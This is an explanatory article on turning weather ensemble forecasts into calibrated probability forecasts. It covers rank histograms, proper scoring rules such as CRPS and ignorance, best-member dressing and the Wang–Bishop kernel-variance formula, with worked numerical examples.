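# Ensemble dressing and Bayesian model averaging: turning an ensemble of forecasts into a calibrated probability forecast

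## Why do ensemble forecasts need correcting, and how is a correction judged?

Ensemble dressing and Bayesian model averaging are statistical methods that turn a set of forecasts into one probability distribution. They were developed in weather forecasting, where a centre runs its model many times and gets, say, fifty temperature forecasts for the same place and hour. The set is an *ensemble*, each forecast in it is a *member*, and the temperature later recorded is the *verification*. Someone deciding whether to salt a road needs the probability of frost. The fraction of members below zero is one estimate, but it is often overconfident because the members tend to lie too close together.

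Dressing replaces each member with a small distribution, the *kernel*, and adds the kernels together. In forecasting, Bayesian model averaging also gives each member a weight, and fits the weights and the width of the kernels to past forecasts. Both methods produce a *predictive distribution*, the probability distribution that the forecaster issues as the forecast. Both are *post-processing*, the statistical correction of a forecast, learned from past forecasts and their verifications.

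### Where the members come from

A weather model starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that merges scattered observations with an earlier forecast. The analysis always contains errors, and these grow as the model runs forward. An ensemble simulates that growth by running the model from several slightly different starting states.

ECMWF's *IFS Documentation Cy50r1* (2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts generates its ensemble in the version that went into operation on 12 May 2026. The centre runs one unperturbed forecast and 50 perturbed ones out to 15 days. To get 50 starting states, it merges observations with a forecast 50 times, adding random noise to the observed values, and then adds disturbances along the patterns that would grow fastest over the next 48 hours (singular vectors). It also perturbs the model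 itself. Weather models use approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as convection and turbulence, and the centre randomly varies 27 elements of those formulas during each run.

A smaller ensemble can get its variety from analyses made by different forecasting centres. *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles* (Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues, 2005) studied a five-member ensemble that the University of Washington ran for the Pacific Northwest. All five members used the same regional model, but each started from a different analysis: three from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, one from the Canadian Meteorological Centre and one from the US Navy. Forecasters also combine ensembles from different models. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) combined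 the UK Met Office's physics-based ensemble with one from an AI model, which learns its dynamics from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion.

None of these recipes accounts for every source of error. Raftery and colleagues list uncertainty about the starting state, the conditions at the edges of a regional model's domain and the model's physics, as well as errors from dividing the atmosphere into grid cells and time steps. They argue that most ensembles represent only some of these sources, and probably only in part. Some degree of *underdispersion* therefore seems inevitable to them. An ensemble is underdispersive when its spread, the scatter of the members around their mean, is too small for the errors that occur, and *overdispersive* when its spread is too large. ECMWF accepts that its 50 repeated analyses would sample the starting uncertainty reliably only if they represented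 every relevant source accurately. Experiments that relied on these analyses alone indicate that they do not yet do so, so the centre adds the fast-growing patterns.

Errors that all members share are worse, because the ensemble's spread doesn't reveal them. If a model runs two degrees too cold in a mountain valley, every member is two degrees too cold. Comparing forecasts with station measurements adds another mismatch, because a model forecasts an average over a grid cell, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one point, which may be well above or below the cell's average elevation.

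### Counting ranks

The usual check on an ensemble's spread is the *rank histogram*, which plots how often the verification falls in each position among the sorted members, counted over many days and places. Five members leave six positions: below all of them, in one of the four gaps, or above all of them. If the members and the verification are independent draws from the same distribution, the verification is equally likely to fall in any of the six. Four of these positions lie between the lowest and highest members, so the ensemble should bracket the verification 4 times in 6, or 66.7% of the time. For $K$ members the figure is $(K-1)/(K+1)$, which is 96.1% for an ensemble of 50.

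The Washington ensemble fell well short of this. Raftery and colleagues checked its 48-hour forecasts for January to June 2000 and found that the verifying value lay within the ensemble's range 29% of the time for surface temperature and 54% for sea level pressure.

An underdispersed ensemble gives a U-shaped rank histogram because the observation falls outside the range of the members too often. Overdispersion gives a hump in the middle, and a constant bias gives a slope. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that these shapes can mislead. An ensemble with the right spread also produces a U if its members run too warm on some days and too cold on others. An unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram, and errors in the observations also distort the shape.

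An ensemble's spread can be too small on average and still carry information about forecast error. Raftery and colleagues compared each day's gap between the highest and lowest member, averaged over the region, with the average absolute error of the ensemble mean. The two were weakly correlated, at 0.18 for temperature and 0.42 for pressure, and the pressure correlation was highly significant. An underdispersed ensemble could produce this result if it represents only some sources of error. Its spread would then rise and fall with the real uncertainty but remain too small overall. A correction should widen the forecast while keeping these daily changes in spread.

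Physics-based ensembles are no longer underdispersive everywhere, although Nkuiate and colleagues call it well known that they are biased and underdispersive. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of spread to error for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaged over six variables, the ratio is 1.24 one day ahead, which is too much spread, and then settles just above 1. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports hump-shaped rank histograms for the same ensemble and U-shaped ones for two AI ensembles, GenCast and FGN.

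Those comparisons mostly judge forecasts against gridded reconstructions of the weather, which gives models better scores than station observations do. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, found that post-processing significantly improved ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensemble forecasts of wind speed at 9,246 stations from July to November 2025. The case for correcting forecasts at a particular place looks as good as it did in 2000, although the correction now has to handle ensembles that are too wide as well as too narrow.

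### Calibrated and sharp

A forecast is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies over many forecasts. Of all the intervals that a forecaster declares 90% likely to hold the verification, 90% should do so. This alone is easy to achieve. *Climatology*, the long-run distribution of the quantity with no regard to current conditions, is calibrated almost by construction. In the Washington temperature data its 66.7% interval did contain 66.7% of the verifications, at an average width of 17.2 kelvins, which is of little use to anyone planning a day. The range of the raw ensemble averaged 2.5 kelvins and missed most of the verifications. (Bayesian model averaging landed in between, calibrated at 5.3 kelvins.)

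*Sharpness* is the narrowness of the predictive distributions, and unlike calibration it depends on the forecasts alone. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) state the aim that post-processing studies still adopt, which is to make the predictive distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a sharp forecast can be overconfident. In *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression* (2014), for example, the raw forecasts of COSMO-DE, a German regional ensemble, were very sharp but severely underdispersive, so a user who relied on them would have underestimated the uncertainty.

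For a full predictive distribution, the counterpart of the rank is the *probability integral transform*, or PIT:

$$p = F(y),$$

where $F$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and $y$ the verification. If the forecast is a Gaussian with mean 10°C and standard deviation 2°C, and the verification is 12°C, the PIT value is 0.84. Over many calibrated forecasts these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat, and its U shapes and humps have the same meanings as in a rank histogram.

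A perfect forecaster has a flat PIT histogram, but imperfect forecasters can have one too, as Gneiting and colleagues showed with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round draws a number $\mu$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and then an outcome from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Here $\mu$ represents everything knowable about today's atmosphere. The ideal forecaster issues the Gaussian around $\mu$. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The "unfocused" forecaster issues an equal mixture of the ideal forecast and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, picks at random among a forecast half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one correctly centred but too wide. All four get essentially flat histograms.

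### Scores

Separating such forecasters takes a *scoring rule*, which assigns a penalty $S(F,y)$ when the forecast was $F$ and the verification turned out to be $y$. Averaged over many cases, the lower penalty wins. For this to be fair the rule has to be *proper*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the condition, which in the notation used here is

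$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

A scoring rule is proper if, when outcomes follow the distribution $G$, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $G$ itself. It is *strictly* proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. For a forecast of rain, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) is a proper score. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating certain rain gives 0.30. The absolute gap is not proper, because the same two forecasts get average penalties of 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

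The *ignorance score*, which statisticians call the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the verification:

$$\mathrm{IGN}(f,y) = -\ln f(y).$$

The Gaussian forecast above, with mean 10°C and standard deviation 2°C, has density 0.121 at 12°C, so its ignorance is 2.11.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative distribution with the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the verification:

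$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2\,dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The second form is the easier one to read: the average distance from the verification, less half the average distance between two draws. The score has the unit of the quantity itself, and for a single-valued forecast it is just the absolute error. For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_K$, Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give

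$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac1K\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

Members at 8, 10 and 12°C with a verification of 13°C score 3 − 0.89 = 2.11. (That this equals the ignorance above is a coincidence.)

The CRPS formula works on a list of numbers, so it can be used to compare a raw ensemble directly with its corrected version. The ignorance score requires a density, which a raw ensemble doesn't provide. Dressing is one way to smooth the ensemble into a density.

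The ignorance score is also much more sensitive to large misses than the CRPS. If the verification is 16°C instead of 12°C, it lies three standard deviations from the Gaussian's mean, and the ignorance is 6.1 and the CRPS 4.9. Halving the standard deviation to 1°C raises the ignorance to 18.9 but the CRPS only to 5.4. One bad miss can therefore dominate an average ignorance score, which Gneiting and colleagues consider a lack of robustness. The difference matters again when a score is used to choose the kernel spread, the standard deviation of the kernels.

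In their simulation the two scores agree:

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval | Ignorance | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that any proper score ranks the true distribution first in the long run, but two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders even with unlimited data. All real forecasters are imperfect, so any claim that one correction beats another is relative to the score used.

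### What a correction learns from

One way to interpret an ensemble is to assume it is a *perfect ensemble*, whose members are drawn from the same distribution as the verification (the value later observed), so they only need smoothing. In *From ensemble forecasts to predictive distribution functions*, Bröcker and Smith (2008) argue that this assumption fails for most real ensembles, if not all. They prefer to treat the ensemble as a source of information and ask how the verification is distributed given that information, which can be learned only from experience with the ensemble.

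*Training data* are past forecasts paired with their verifications. A method uses them to estimate its bias correction, weights and kernel spread. Raftery and colleagues used a sliding window of the 25 most recent days. A fair test scores the method on cases outside the training data. Nkuiate and colleagues, for instance, fitted their corrections on October 2024 and tested them on the following three months.

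Past data can show how a single member tends to perform only if that member is the same kind of forecast every day. In the Washington ensemble, one member always started from the US Navy's analysis. Its root-mean-square temperature error was 3.76 kelvins, against 3.15 for the best of the five, so it can be given less weight. ECMWF's 50 perturbed members are statistically indistinguishable, as Kocsis and Baran note. A member's number carries no information from one day to the next, so the members are *exchangeable* and it is natural to weight them equally. ECMWF's unperturbed forecast can be told apart from the others, so Bayesian model averaging can give it its own weight, though Bröcker and Smith choose to treat it like the rest.

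Exchangeability in this sense concerns only the members. The 4-in-6 calculation also requires the verification to be exchangeable with them. An ensemble can easily meet the first condition and fail the second, and then equal weights are right but the spread is still wrong.

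## What does it mean to dress an ensemble, and which past errors should the kernel represent?

Suppose that the three members of a small ensemble forecast 1, 2 and 4°C for a road tonight. None of them lies below zero, so counting members gives no chance of frost at all. Dressing places a kernel on each member and averages the three kernels. For members $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and a kernel spread $\sigma$, the predictive density at a value $y$ is

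$$p(y)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac1\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-x_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability that the verification will not exceed a threshold $q$ is the average of $K$ Gaussian probabilities,

$$\Pr(Y\le q)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-x_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function that belongs to $\varphi$. With a kernel spread of 1.5°C, the three kernels have 25%, 9% and 0.4% of their probability below zero, which makes the chance of frost about 12%.

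Wilks and Hamill, in *Comparison of Ensemble-MOS Methods Using GFS Reforecasts*, use the formula in this form after subtracting the ensemble mean's average past error from every member. This shifts every member equally without changing their spread, so the kernel needs to represent only the errors that remain after the bias is removed.

The average of Gaussian kernels need not be Gaussian. If a cold front passes before midnight in half the members and after midnight in the other half, the midnight temperatures fall into two groups. The dressed forecast then has two peaks if the groups are tight and lie more than twice the kernel spread σ apart. With a larger σ, the peaks merge into one.

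### The mean and variance of a dressed forecast

To draw a value $Y$ from a dressed forecast, pick one member at random and add kernel noise $e$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise averages out, so the mean of the dressed forecast is the ensemble mean $\bar x$. For the variance, start with the average square:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2]=\frac1K\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i+e)^2\big]=\sigma^2+\frac1K\sum_i x_i^2 .$$

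Subtracting $\bar x^2$ leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sigma^2+s^2,\qquad s^2=\frac1K\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

The variance of the dressed forecast is the kernel variance plus the ensemble variance. Bröcker and Smith prove this for every kernel with mean zero and unit variance, Gaussian or not. In the road example the ensemble variance is 1.56 and the kernel variance 2.25, so dressing raises the standard deviation from 1.25°C to 1.95°C.

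The width of the forecast still varies from day to day with the ensemble's spread. With the same σ of 1.5°C, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.6°C on a day when the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.5°C, and 3.4°C on a day when it is 3°C.

But plain dressing cannot narrow an ensemble that is too widely spread. If the ensemble's standard deviation $s$ is 3°C where 2°C would be right, a kernel with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1°C widens it to 3.16°C, and even a $\sigma$ of zero leaves it at 3°C. Bröcker and Smith therefore multiply the members by a factor $a$, which changes the variance to $\sigma^2+a^2s^2$, so an $a$ below 1 can narrow the forecast.

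### Double counting

For a single forecast, the kernel is easy to choose. It is the distribution of the forecast's past errors after subtracting their average. This kernel has the same width on settled and stormy days, but that width is right on average.

Doing the same for every member of an ensemble counts part of the uncertainty twice. Suppose that the verification varies around some centre with variance $T^2$, that the members scatter around the same centre with variance $S^2$, and that they do so independently. A single member's error, $y-x_i$, then has variance $T^2+S^2$. Take that as the kernel variance, add the ensemble variance, which is close to $S^2$ when there are many members, and the dressed forecast has variance

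$$(T^2+S^2)+S^2=T^2+2S^2 .$$

With many members the ensemble mean lies almost at the centre, and the correct variance is $T^2$, so the dressed variance is too large by $2S^2$. One $S^2$ comes from each member's distance from the centre, which is part of its past error, and the other comes from the scatter of the kernels. For a perfect ensemble, where $S=T$, the dressed variance is three times too large. If both standard deviations are 2°C, the dressed forecast has a standard deviation of 3.5°C.

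The kernel should therefore represent only the error that the ensemble spread leaves out, such as error from faults in the model and from uncertainty about the starting state that the perturbations missed. That part is hard to isolate in an archive that holds only total errors.

### The best member

Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, proposed using only the errors of the *best member*, the one closest to the verification. They split the verification into two parts,

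$$y=x+\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the part that the model can simulate and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. If one member of the ensemble has the right $x$, its error is $\varepsilon$ alone. The other members differ from the verification partly because they started from the wrong state, and the ensemble spread already covers that.

Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Take an archive of past ensembles and their verifications, and describe each forecast by $d$ numbers, for instance the temperature at one place on each of the next ten days.
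2. For each past ensemble, compute the normalised distance of every member $i$ from the verification,
$$R_{i,d}^2=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{(x_{i,k}-y_k)^2}{s_k^2},$$
where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts of variable $k$. Dividing by it puts temperatures and pressures on one scale.
3. Pick the member with the smallest distance and store its errors on all $d$ variables as one set.
4. For a new forecast, draw stored sets at random and add them to each member. With ten draws per member, an ensemble of 50 becomes one of 500.

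Storing the errors as a set preserves their correlations. If best members that were too cold on day 3 were usually too cold on day 4 as well, the errors added in dressing will be correlated in the same way. Roulston and Smith resample the stored errors directly. A forecaster who wants the smooth formula can instead use a Gaussian kernel with the same variance as the stored errors.

The search for the best member needs many variables, even if the forecaster cares about only one. In a two-variable example, the verification is (0, 0), member E forecasts (0.1, 2) and member H forecasts (0.4, 0.3). On the first variable alone, E is the best member, with an error of 0.1, although it is far off on the second. On both variables together, H is the best member, and its error on the first variable is 0.4. E was close on the first variable by chance, and a kernel built from such errors is too narrow.

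Roulston and Smith call E a *false best member* because it is the best member when the search uses $d$ variables but not when it uses one more. They compute the fraction of false best members over the archive and add variables until that fraction stops falling. The extra variables can be the same quantity at other places or lead times, or different quantities.

The stored errors also depend on ensemble size. With only one member, the best-member error is the ordinary forecast error, and the method reduces to dressing a single forecast. With more members, one is more likely to land near the verification. If members lie at random along a line, doubling their number roughly halves the distance from a given point to the nearest member. With $d$ equally uncertain variables, the same doubling multiplies that distance by about $2^{-1/d}$, a reduction of only 7% for ten variables. A kernel fitted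 to a 50-member ensemble is therefore too narrow for a 10-member one.

Some shrinkage of the kernel is desirable, because a very large, perfect ensemble needs hardly any smoothing. By analogy with density estimation theory, Bröcker and Smith expect the kernel spread for a perfect ensemble to go to zero as the number of members $K$ grows, but more slowly than $1/K$. They expect best-member errors to behave this way.

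### Tests on a toy atmosphere and on real forecasts

Roulston and Smith first tried the method on the Lorenz-95 system, a set of equations that Edward Lorenz introduced as a simple analogue of the atmosphere. The simulated truth had eight slow variables arranged in a ring, each interacting with four fast variables that changed ten times as quickly and were a tenth of the size. The forecast model contained only the slow variables and replaced the effect of the fast ones with a linear formula, so it had a built-in fault. They also added noise to the starting values, about 1% of the variables' range, and built ensembles of 2 to 32 members by adding more noise of the same size.

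They searched for the best member along the forecast trajectory of a single slow variable. The fraction of false best members fell quickly as the trajectory lengthened to about 1.2 time units, then stayed near 7%. They used 4 time units for the actual search.

An ensemble with more members has an advantage in any probability score, so they gave every dressed forecast 512 values: 16 around each of 32 members, 256 around each of 2, or 512 around a single forecast. They scored 1,000 new cases with the ignorance score, computed in base 2 from the probabilities of bins 2 units wide. At a lead time of 2 units, the dressed 32-member ensemble beat the dressed single forecast by 0.6 bits, which means it gave the bin containing the verification about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Each doubling of the ensemble size improved the score by about 0.1 bits.

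The gain came from the dressed ensemble's changing width. Dressing a single forecast puts the same error distribution around it every time, which is too narrow when the system is in an unpredictable state and too wide when it is in a predictable one. The dressed ensemble was narrower in predictable states because its members were closer together.

The second test used the European Centre's real temperature forecasts for Tromsø, London Heathrow, Frankfurt and Warsaw. The archive of errors ran from February to December 1999, and the test from January to November 2000. Roulston and Smith put two values around each of the 51 members and 102 around the centre's single forecast from a higher-resolution version of the model.

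At Heathrow the fraction of false best members fell steeply as the search period grew from one day to four, and levelled off at just over 20% beyond about five days, much higher than in the toy system. The study used all ten days for the search. The best members' errors were larger than the ensemble spread at short lead times and about equal to it at eight days, so most of the early uncertainty had to come from the kernels.

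At lead times beyond four days, the dressed ensemble scored significantly better than the dressed single forecast at all four stations. Roulston and Smith express the gain as the profit of a gambler who bets with the ensemble against odds set from the single forecast. At 150 hours the profit per bet is about 15% (roughly 0.2 bits) for Tromsø and over 40% (roughly 0.5 bits) for Heathrow. The gain was much smaller at shorter lead times because the members of the centre's ensembles stayed close together for the first 48 hours.

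Both tests show that an ensemble contains information about each day's predictability that a single forecast lacks. They are weaker evidence that the best member's errors are the right size, since a somewhat wider or narrower kernel might also have beaten the single forecast. The only other kernel Roulston and Smith tried came from a deliberately poor search.

### How many variables should the search use?

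For that poor search, Roulston and Smith assumed a user who wants only the temperature four days ahead, and picked the best members by their errors on day 4 alone. The stored errors for day 4 had a much smaller variance than those from the ten-day search, and the dressed ensemble scored worse at every lead time. On day 4 it was in most cases worse than the dressed single forecast.

They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose that one of the $K$ members has the right $x$, that $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $m$ variables, and that its components are uncorrelated. Each member then has some probability of being the right one, a form of assignment that Bayesian model averaging also uses. If the ensemble spread in each variable is $S$, the right member's probability is roughly

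$$p\approx\frac{1}{1+K\exp\!\big(-mS^2/2\sigma^2\big)} .$$

For 51 members and a spread equal to σ, this is 3% with one variable, 74% with ten and over 99% with twenty. If the spread is twice σ, three variables give 89%. A larger ensemble needs more variables to reach the same percentage, because it has more wrong members that can come close by chance. Temperatures on successive days are correlated, so ten days at one station count as fewer than ten variables.

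All of this assumes that one member has the right $x$. Wang and Bishop dispute that assumption in *Ensemble Augmentation with a New Dressing Kernel*. They argue that a well-made ensemble gives all its members the same error statistics, so when members are compared on everything the model simulates, even the worst should be hardly worse than the best.

Wang (2004), in *Ensemble Forecasting with the Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter*, tested best-member dressing with random numbers. In each case Wang drew between 1 and 20 members from a Gaussian with variance 20 and the verification from a Gaussian with the same mean and an equal or larger variance. The test had only one variable, so false best members could not occur, but the method still gave the wrong spread in almost every case. The spread was correct for a single member, but among larger ensembles it was correct at only one size for each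 degree of underdispersion.

The variance formula explains why. For the forecast to have the same variance as the verification, the kernel variance must equal the verification's variance minus the ensemble's. That difference doesn't depend on the number of members, but the nearest member's error shrinks as members are added. A kernel based on that error is therefore too wide for small ensembles and too narrow for large ones. If the ensemble already has the right spread, the difference is zero, but the nearest member still has some error, so dressing makes the forecast too wide at any ensemble size. The members here are independent draws that have the right $x$ only by chance.

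Wang then dressed a 16-member ensemble from an atmospheric model, the NCAR Community Climate Model, with errors from the summer of 1999 and tested it on the summer of 2001. The forecasts were of the west–east wind about 5.5 kilometres up, at 14 points over the eastern United States. Roulston had advised Wang and Bishop to search, where feasible, over all quantities, places and lead times that have verifications. The widest search therefore compared winds at sites around the globe over all ten days, and two narrower ones used only the 14 points. Rank histograms showed these faults in the dressed ensembles:

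| Search for the best member | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sites around the globe, days 1–10 | days 1–10 | never |
| 14 points, day 1 up to the day forecast | days 1–7 | never |
| 14 points, only the day forecast | days 1–2 | days 8–10 |

In the global search, the best member's error variance was only 10% below the worst member's, because the distance adds up so many separate errors that the differences between members average out. The "best" member's error is then close to a typical member's full error, and the double counting that the method was meant to prevent returns. Searching more widely avoids choosing a member that is close only by chance, but it moves the kernel towards that full error.

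The damage to the scores varied. Wang used the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, over four equally likely categories of wind. With the global search, the dressed ensemble scored worse than the raw ensemble on days 1 and 2 but significantly better from day 5 on. The two narrower searches scored about as well as a kernel Wang and Bishop had designed to give the right variance, despite the faults in their rank histograms.

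There is also other evidence against a single best member. In *On the Challenges of Identifying the “Best” Ensemble Member in Operational Forecasting*, Bright and Nutter ranked the 15 members of a US short-range ensemble over 24 days in August 2003, using 22 variables and a distance modelled on Roulston and Smith's. The correlation between a member's rank at 15 hours and its rank one to two days later fell from about 0.5 to 0.3. They were testing whether forecasters could pick a member early and trust it, and found that they could not. Roulston and Smith choose the best member afterwards, so their method does not need the early best member to stay the best. But if the best member keeps changing, the one chosen over ten days is a compromise, and it is hard to argue that it had the right $x$ throughout.

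Another problem with searching on a single variable is that the best member's error depends on its rank. Fortin and Favre, in *Taking into Account the Rank of a Member Within the Ensemble*, point out that an inner member can be the best only if its error is at most half the gap to the neighbour on that side. The lowest and highest members have no such limit on their outer sides. They are also the best member more often when the ensemble is underdispersive, because the verification then often falls outside the ensemble's range. Using the same kernel and weight for every member ignores both facts.

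The number of variables used to pick the best member therefore sets the kernel spread indirectly. Roulston and Smith choose that number using the fraction of false best members, which measures whether the same member stays closest as variables are added, not whether the dressed forecast has the right spread. In Wang's random-number experiment, every best member was a true one and the spread was still wrong. Roulston and Smith's own case, ten days at one station, lies somewhere between Wang's extremes, which may be why the method did well there.

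Wilks and Hamill remark that defining the best member can be problematic in real forecasts. In their comparison, they used the kernel variance of Wang and Bishop, who calculate it from the errors of the ensemble mean without identifying a best member.

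## How can the kernel spread be worked out from the forecast's variance?

Wang and Bishop (2005), in *Improvement of ensemble reliability with a new dressing kernel*, derive the kernel variance from a property that the dressed forecast should have, without using a best member. If the verification behaves like one more dressed member, two dressed members should be as far apart, on average, as a dressed member and the verification. They measure distance as squared distance, averaged over a season of past forecasts.

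### Equal distances

Suppose that the forecaster has already removed the average bias. As in the double-counting example, $S^2$ is the variance of the members around their centre and $T^2$ that of the verification around the same centre. Take two dressed members made from different original members. Each differs from the centre by its own scatter and its own kernel noise, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i+e_i-x_j-e_j)^2\big]=2S^2+2\sigma^2 .$$

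For a dressed member and the verification,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i+e_i-y)^2\big]=S^2+\sigma^2+T^2 .$$

The two are equal when $\sigma^2=T^2-S^2$. The kernel supplies exactly the variance that the ensemble lacks.

Nobody observes the centre, so the forecaster has to use the ensemble mean $\bar x$. The mean of $K$ members misses the centre with variance $S^2/K$. If that miss is unrelated to the verification's own departure from the centre, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is

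$$\mathrm{MSE}=T^2+\frac{S^2}{K}.$$

Replacing $T^2$ in the condition gives the formula that Wang derives:

$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{MSE}-\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)S^2 ,$$

where $S^2$ is now the ensemble variance averaged over the training data. It needs the divisor $K-1$ instead of $K$, because members lie closer to their own mean than to the centre.

For example, if a 10-member ensemble has a mean squared error of 9 and a variance of 4 (in squared degrees), the kernel variance is 9 − 1.1 × 4 = 4.6, so the kernel spread is 2.1°C. With a single member, there is no ensemble variance to subtract, so the kernel variance is the ordinary error variance.

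Wang repeated the random-number experiment that had exposed the flaws in the best-member method, using the new kernel. The spread was correct for every ensemble size from 1 to 20 and every degree of underdispersion. This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence for anything else, because the experiment measured reliability by the same two distances that the formula makes equal.

### Matching the error of the mean

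There is another natural target. Over many cases, a calibrated forecast should have a variance equal to the mean squared error of its own mean. The dressed distribution has the kernel variance plus the ensemble variance with divisor $K$, which is $(1-1/K)S^2$. Setting the sum equal to the mean squared error gives

$$\sigma^2=\mathrm{MSE}-\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)S^2 .$$

In the example this is 9 − 3.6 = 5.4 instead of 4.6. The gap is $2S^2/K$, or 0.8.

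The gap appears even with a perfect ensemble. Suppose ten members and the verification all have variance 4 around the same centre. The ensemble mean misses the centre slightly, which raises its mean squared error to 4.4, and the members have a variance of only 3.6 around their own mean. Each effect adds 0.4 to the gap. The equal-distance formula gives a kernel variance of zero, while the second formula gives 0.8, a kernel spread of 0.9°C. So even a perfect ensemble, if it is small, needs a kernel for the dressed distribution to be wide enough. With 50 members the kernel spread falls to 0.4°C.

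The two conditions cannot both hold for a small ensemble. Wang recommends the equal-distance formula to users who need a probability distribution, and the other formula to those who rely only on the ensemble mean. That advice is hard to accept for a forecaster who issues the smooth dressed density, because the equal-distance kernel variance of 4.6 gives the density a variance of 8.2, while its mean has a squared error of 9. The equal-distance formula is better suited to a set of $K$ values, one drawn around each member, because those values and the verification then have the same variance around the centre. Wang found that above about ten members a kernel that satisfies one condition exactly satisfies the other approximately, so the choice matters mostly for small ensembles.

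### When the ensemble is already too wide

Both formulas subtract one variance from another, so the result can be negative, which is impossible for a kernel's variance. For example, if the ten members have a variance of 5 and their mean has a squared error of 4, the equal-distance formula gives 4 − 5.5 = −1.5 and the second formula gives −0.5.

This case was rare when Wilks and Hamill fitted the kernel to 15-member temperature and precipitation forecasts from a US global model. When it occurred, they set the kernel variance to zero. The forecast probability is then the fraction of bias-corrected members below the threshold, and the forecast stays too wide.

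The failure is probably more common with current ensembles. At the spread-to-error ratio of 1.24 that Almeida and colleagues reported for the European Centre's ensemble one day ahead, the kernel variance would be roughly minus half the mean squared error. That ratio comes from gridded data, and the larger errors at stations would make the kernel variance larger.

A small positive result can also be a problem. If the members' variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 3.7, the second formula gives a kernel variance of 0.1, which is a kernel spread of only 0.3°C. The total variance is right, but matching it doesn't control the shape of the density, which here consists of narrow spikes with almost no probability in any wide gap between members.

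### Several variables at once

The same argument works for a list of variables, such as the wind at several sites or the temperature on successive days. The kernel variance becomes a covariance matrix,

$$\mathbf Q=\mathbf M-\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)\mathbf S ,$$

where $\mathbf M$ holds the average products of the ensemble mean's errors and $\mathbf S$ the average ensemble covariances. Now the ensemble can be too narrow in one combination of variables and too wide in another.

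In an example with two sites and an ensemble so large that $1/K$ hardly matters, the error variance is 6 at each site and the error covariance is 4, while the ensemble has variances of 4 and a covariance of 1. The matrix $\mathbf Q$ then has 2 on its diagonal and 3 elsewhere. Its *eigenvectors*, the directions along which the missing variation splits into uncorrelated parts, are the sum of the two sites and their difference. The eigenvalue for the sum is 5, so the ensemble is far too narrow in that direction. The eigenvalue for the difference is −1, so the ensemble is too spread out in that direction.

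Wang dresses only along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. For each one, the procedure draws a Gaussian random number whose variance is the eigenvalue, multiplies the eigenvector by it, and adds the result to the member. In the example, both sites receive the same noise with variance 2.5. The ensemble then has a variance of 6.5 at each site instead of the correct 6, and a covariance of 3.5 instead of 4. Leaving out the negative direction is a compromise that can make the forecast distributions of individual variables too wide.

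Wang's main test used the same wind forecasts and the same two summers as the best-member test, and added 32 noise vectors to each of the 16 members to make 512 dressed members. A chi-squared test of the rank histograms rejected flatness for the raw ensemble at every lead time. The probability that a reliable ensemble would produce such an uneven histogram was 0.0007 on day 1 and below one in ten billion from day 2 on. After dressing, that probability was above 0.12 on all ten days, so the test found no sign of a wrong spread.

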